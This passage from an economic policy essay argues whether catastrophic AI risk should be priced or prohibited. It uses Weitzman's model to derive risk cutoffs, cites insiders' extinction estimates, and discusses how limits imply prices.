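The case for prohibition becomes stronger as the risk grows, because above some level no payment can compensate people for it. We can calculate that level with Weitzman's model. With *η* = 2 and *λ* = 100, a person would need to double their consumption to accept a 0.5% risk of death. Extra consumption loses value as people get richer, so above a risk of 1/(1 + *λ*), or about 1%, no amount would be enough. With *λ* = 1,000, the cutoff is about 0.1%, or 1,000 risk units.

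These cutoffs assume that people must spend the money at once, and they would be much higher if people could spread it over their lives. But society cannot make everyone much richer at the same time just by moving money around, because somebody has to produce the extra goods. Some insiders' estimates of the danger are far above these cutoffs. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI labs were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

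Supporters of pricing can reply that a limit still implies a price. Suppose the law bans any developer from creating more than 10 risk units and charges nothing below that. A developer creating 9 units could remove one for $50 million, but has no financial reason to do so. By allowing that unit, the government has implicitly valued it at less than $50 million, or about $150,000 per expected American death. The Regulatory Policy Committee similarly argues that common carbon values stop government departments from implicitly valuing emissions differently.

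This is a good argument for charging developers for the risk that remains below a limit, but it does not show that they should be allowed to pay to take any risk. An implicit price reflects a government's decision, which may be wrong. Someone who favors prohibition can accept a price for 9 units and still hold that nobody should be allowed to buy 10,000.

A ban, like other safety rules, may need only a rough estimate of the risk. The expert estimates converted earlier all put the risk from AI as a whole above 10 units a year, so those experts could agree that it exceeds a limit of 10. They would disagree about whether it exceeds a limit of 1,000, because some of their estimates are above that figure and others are below it.
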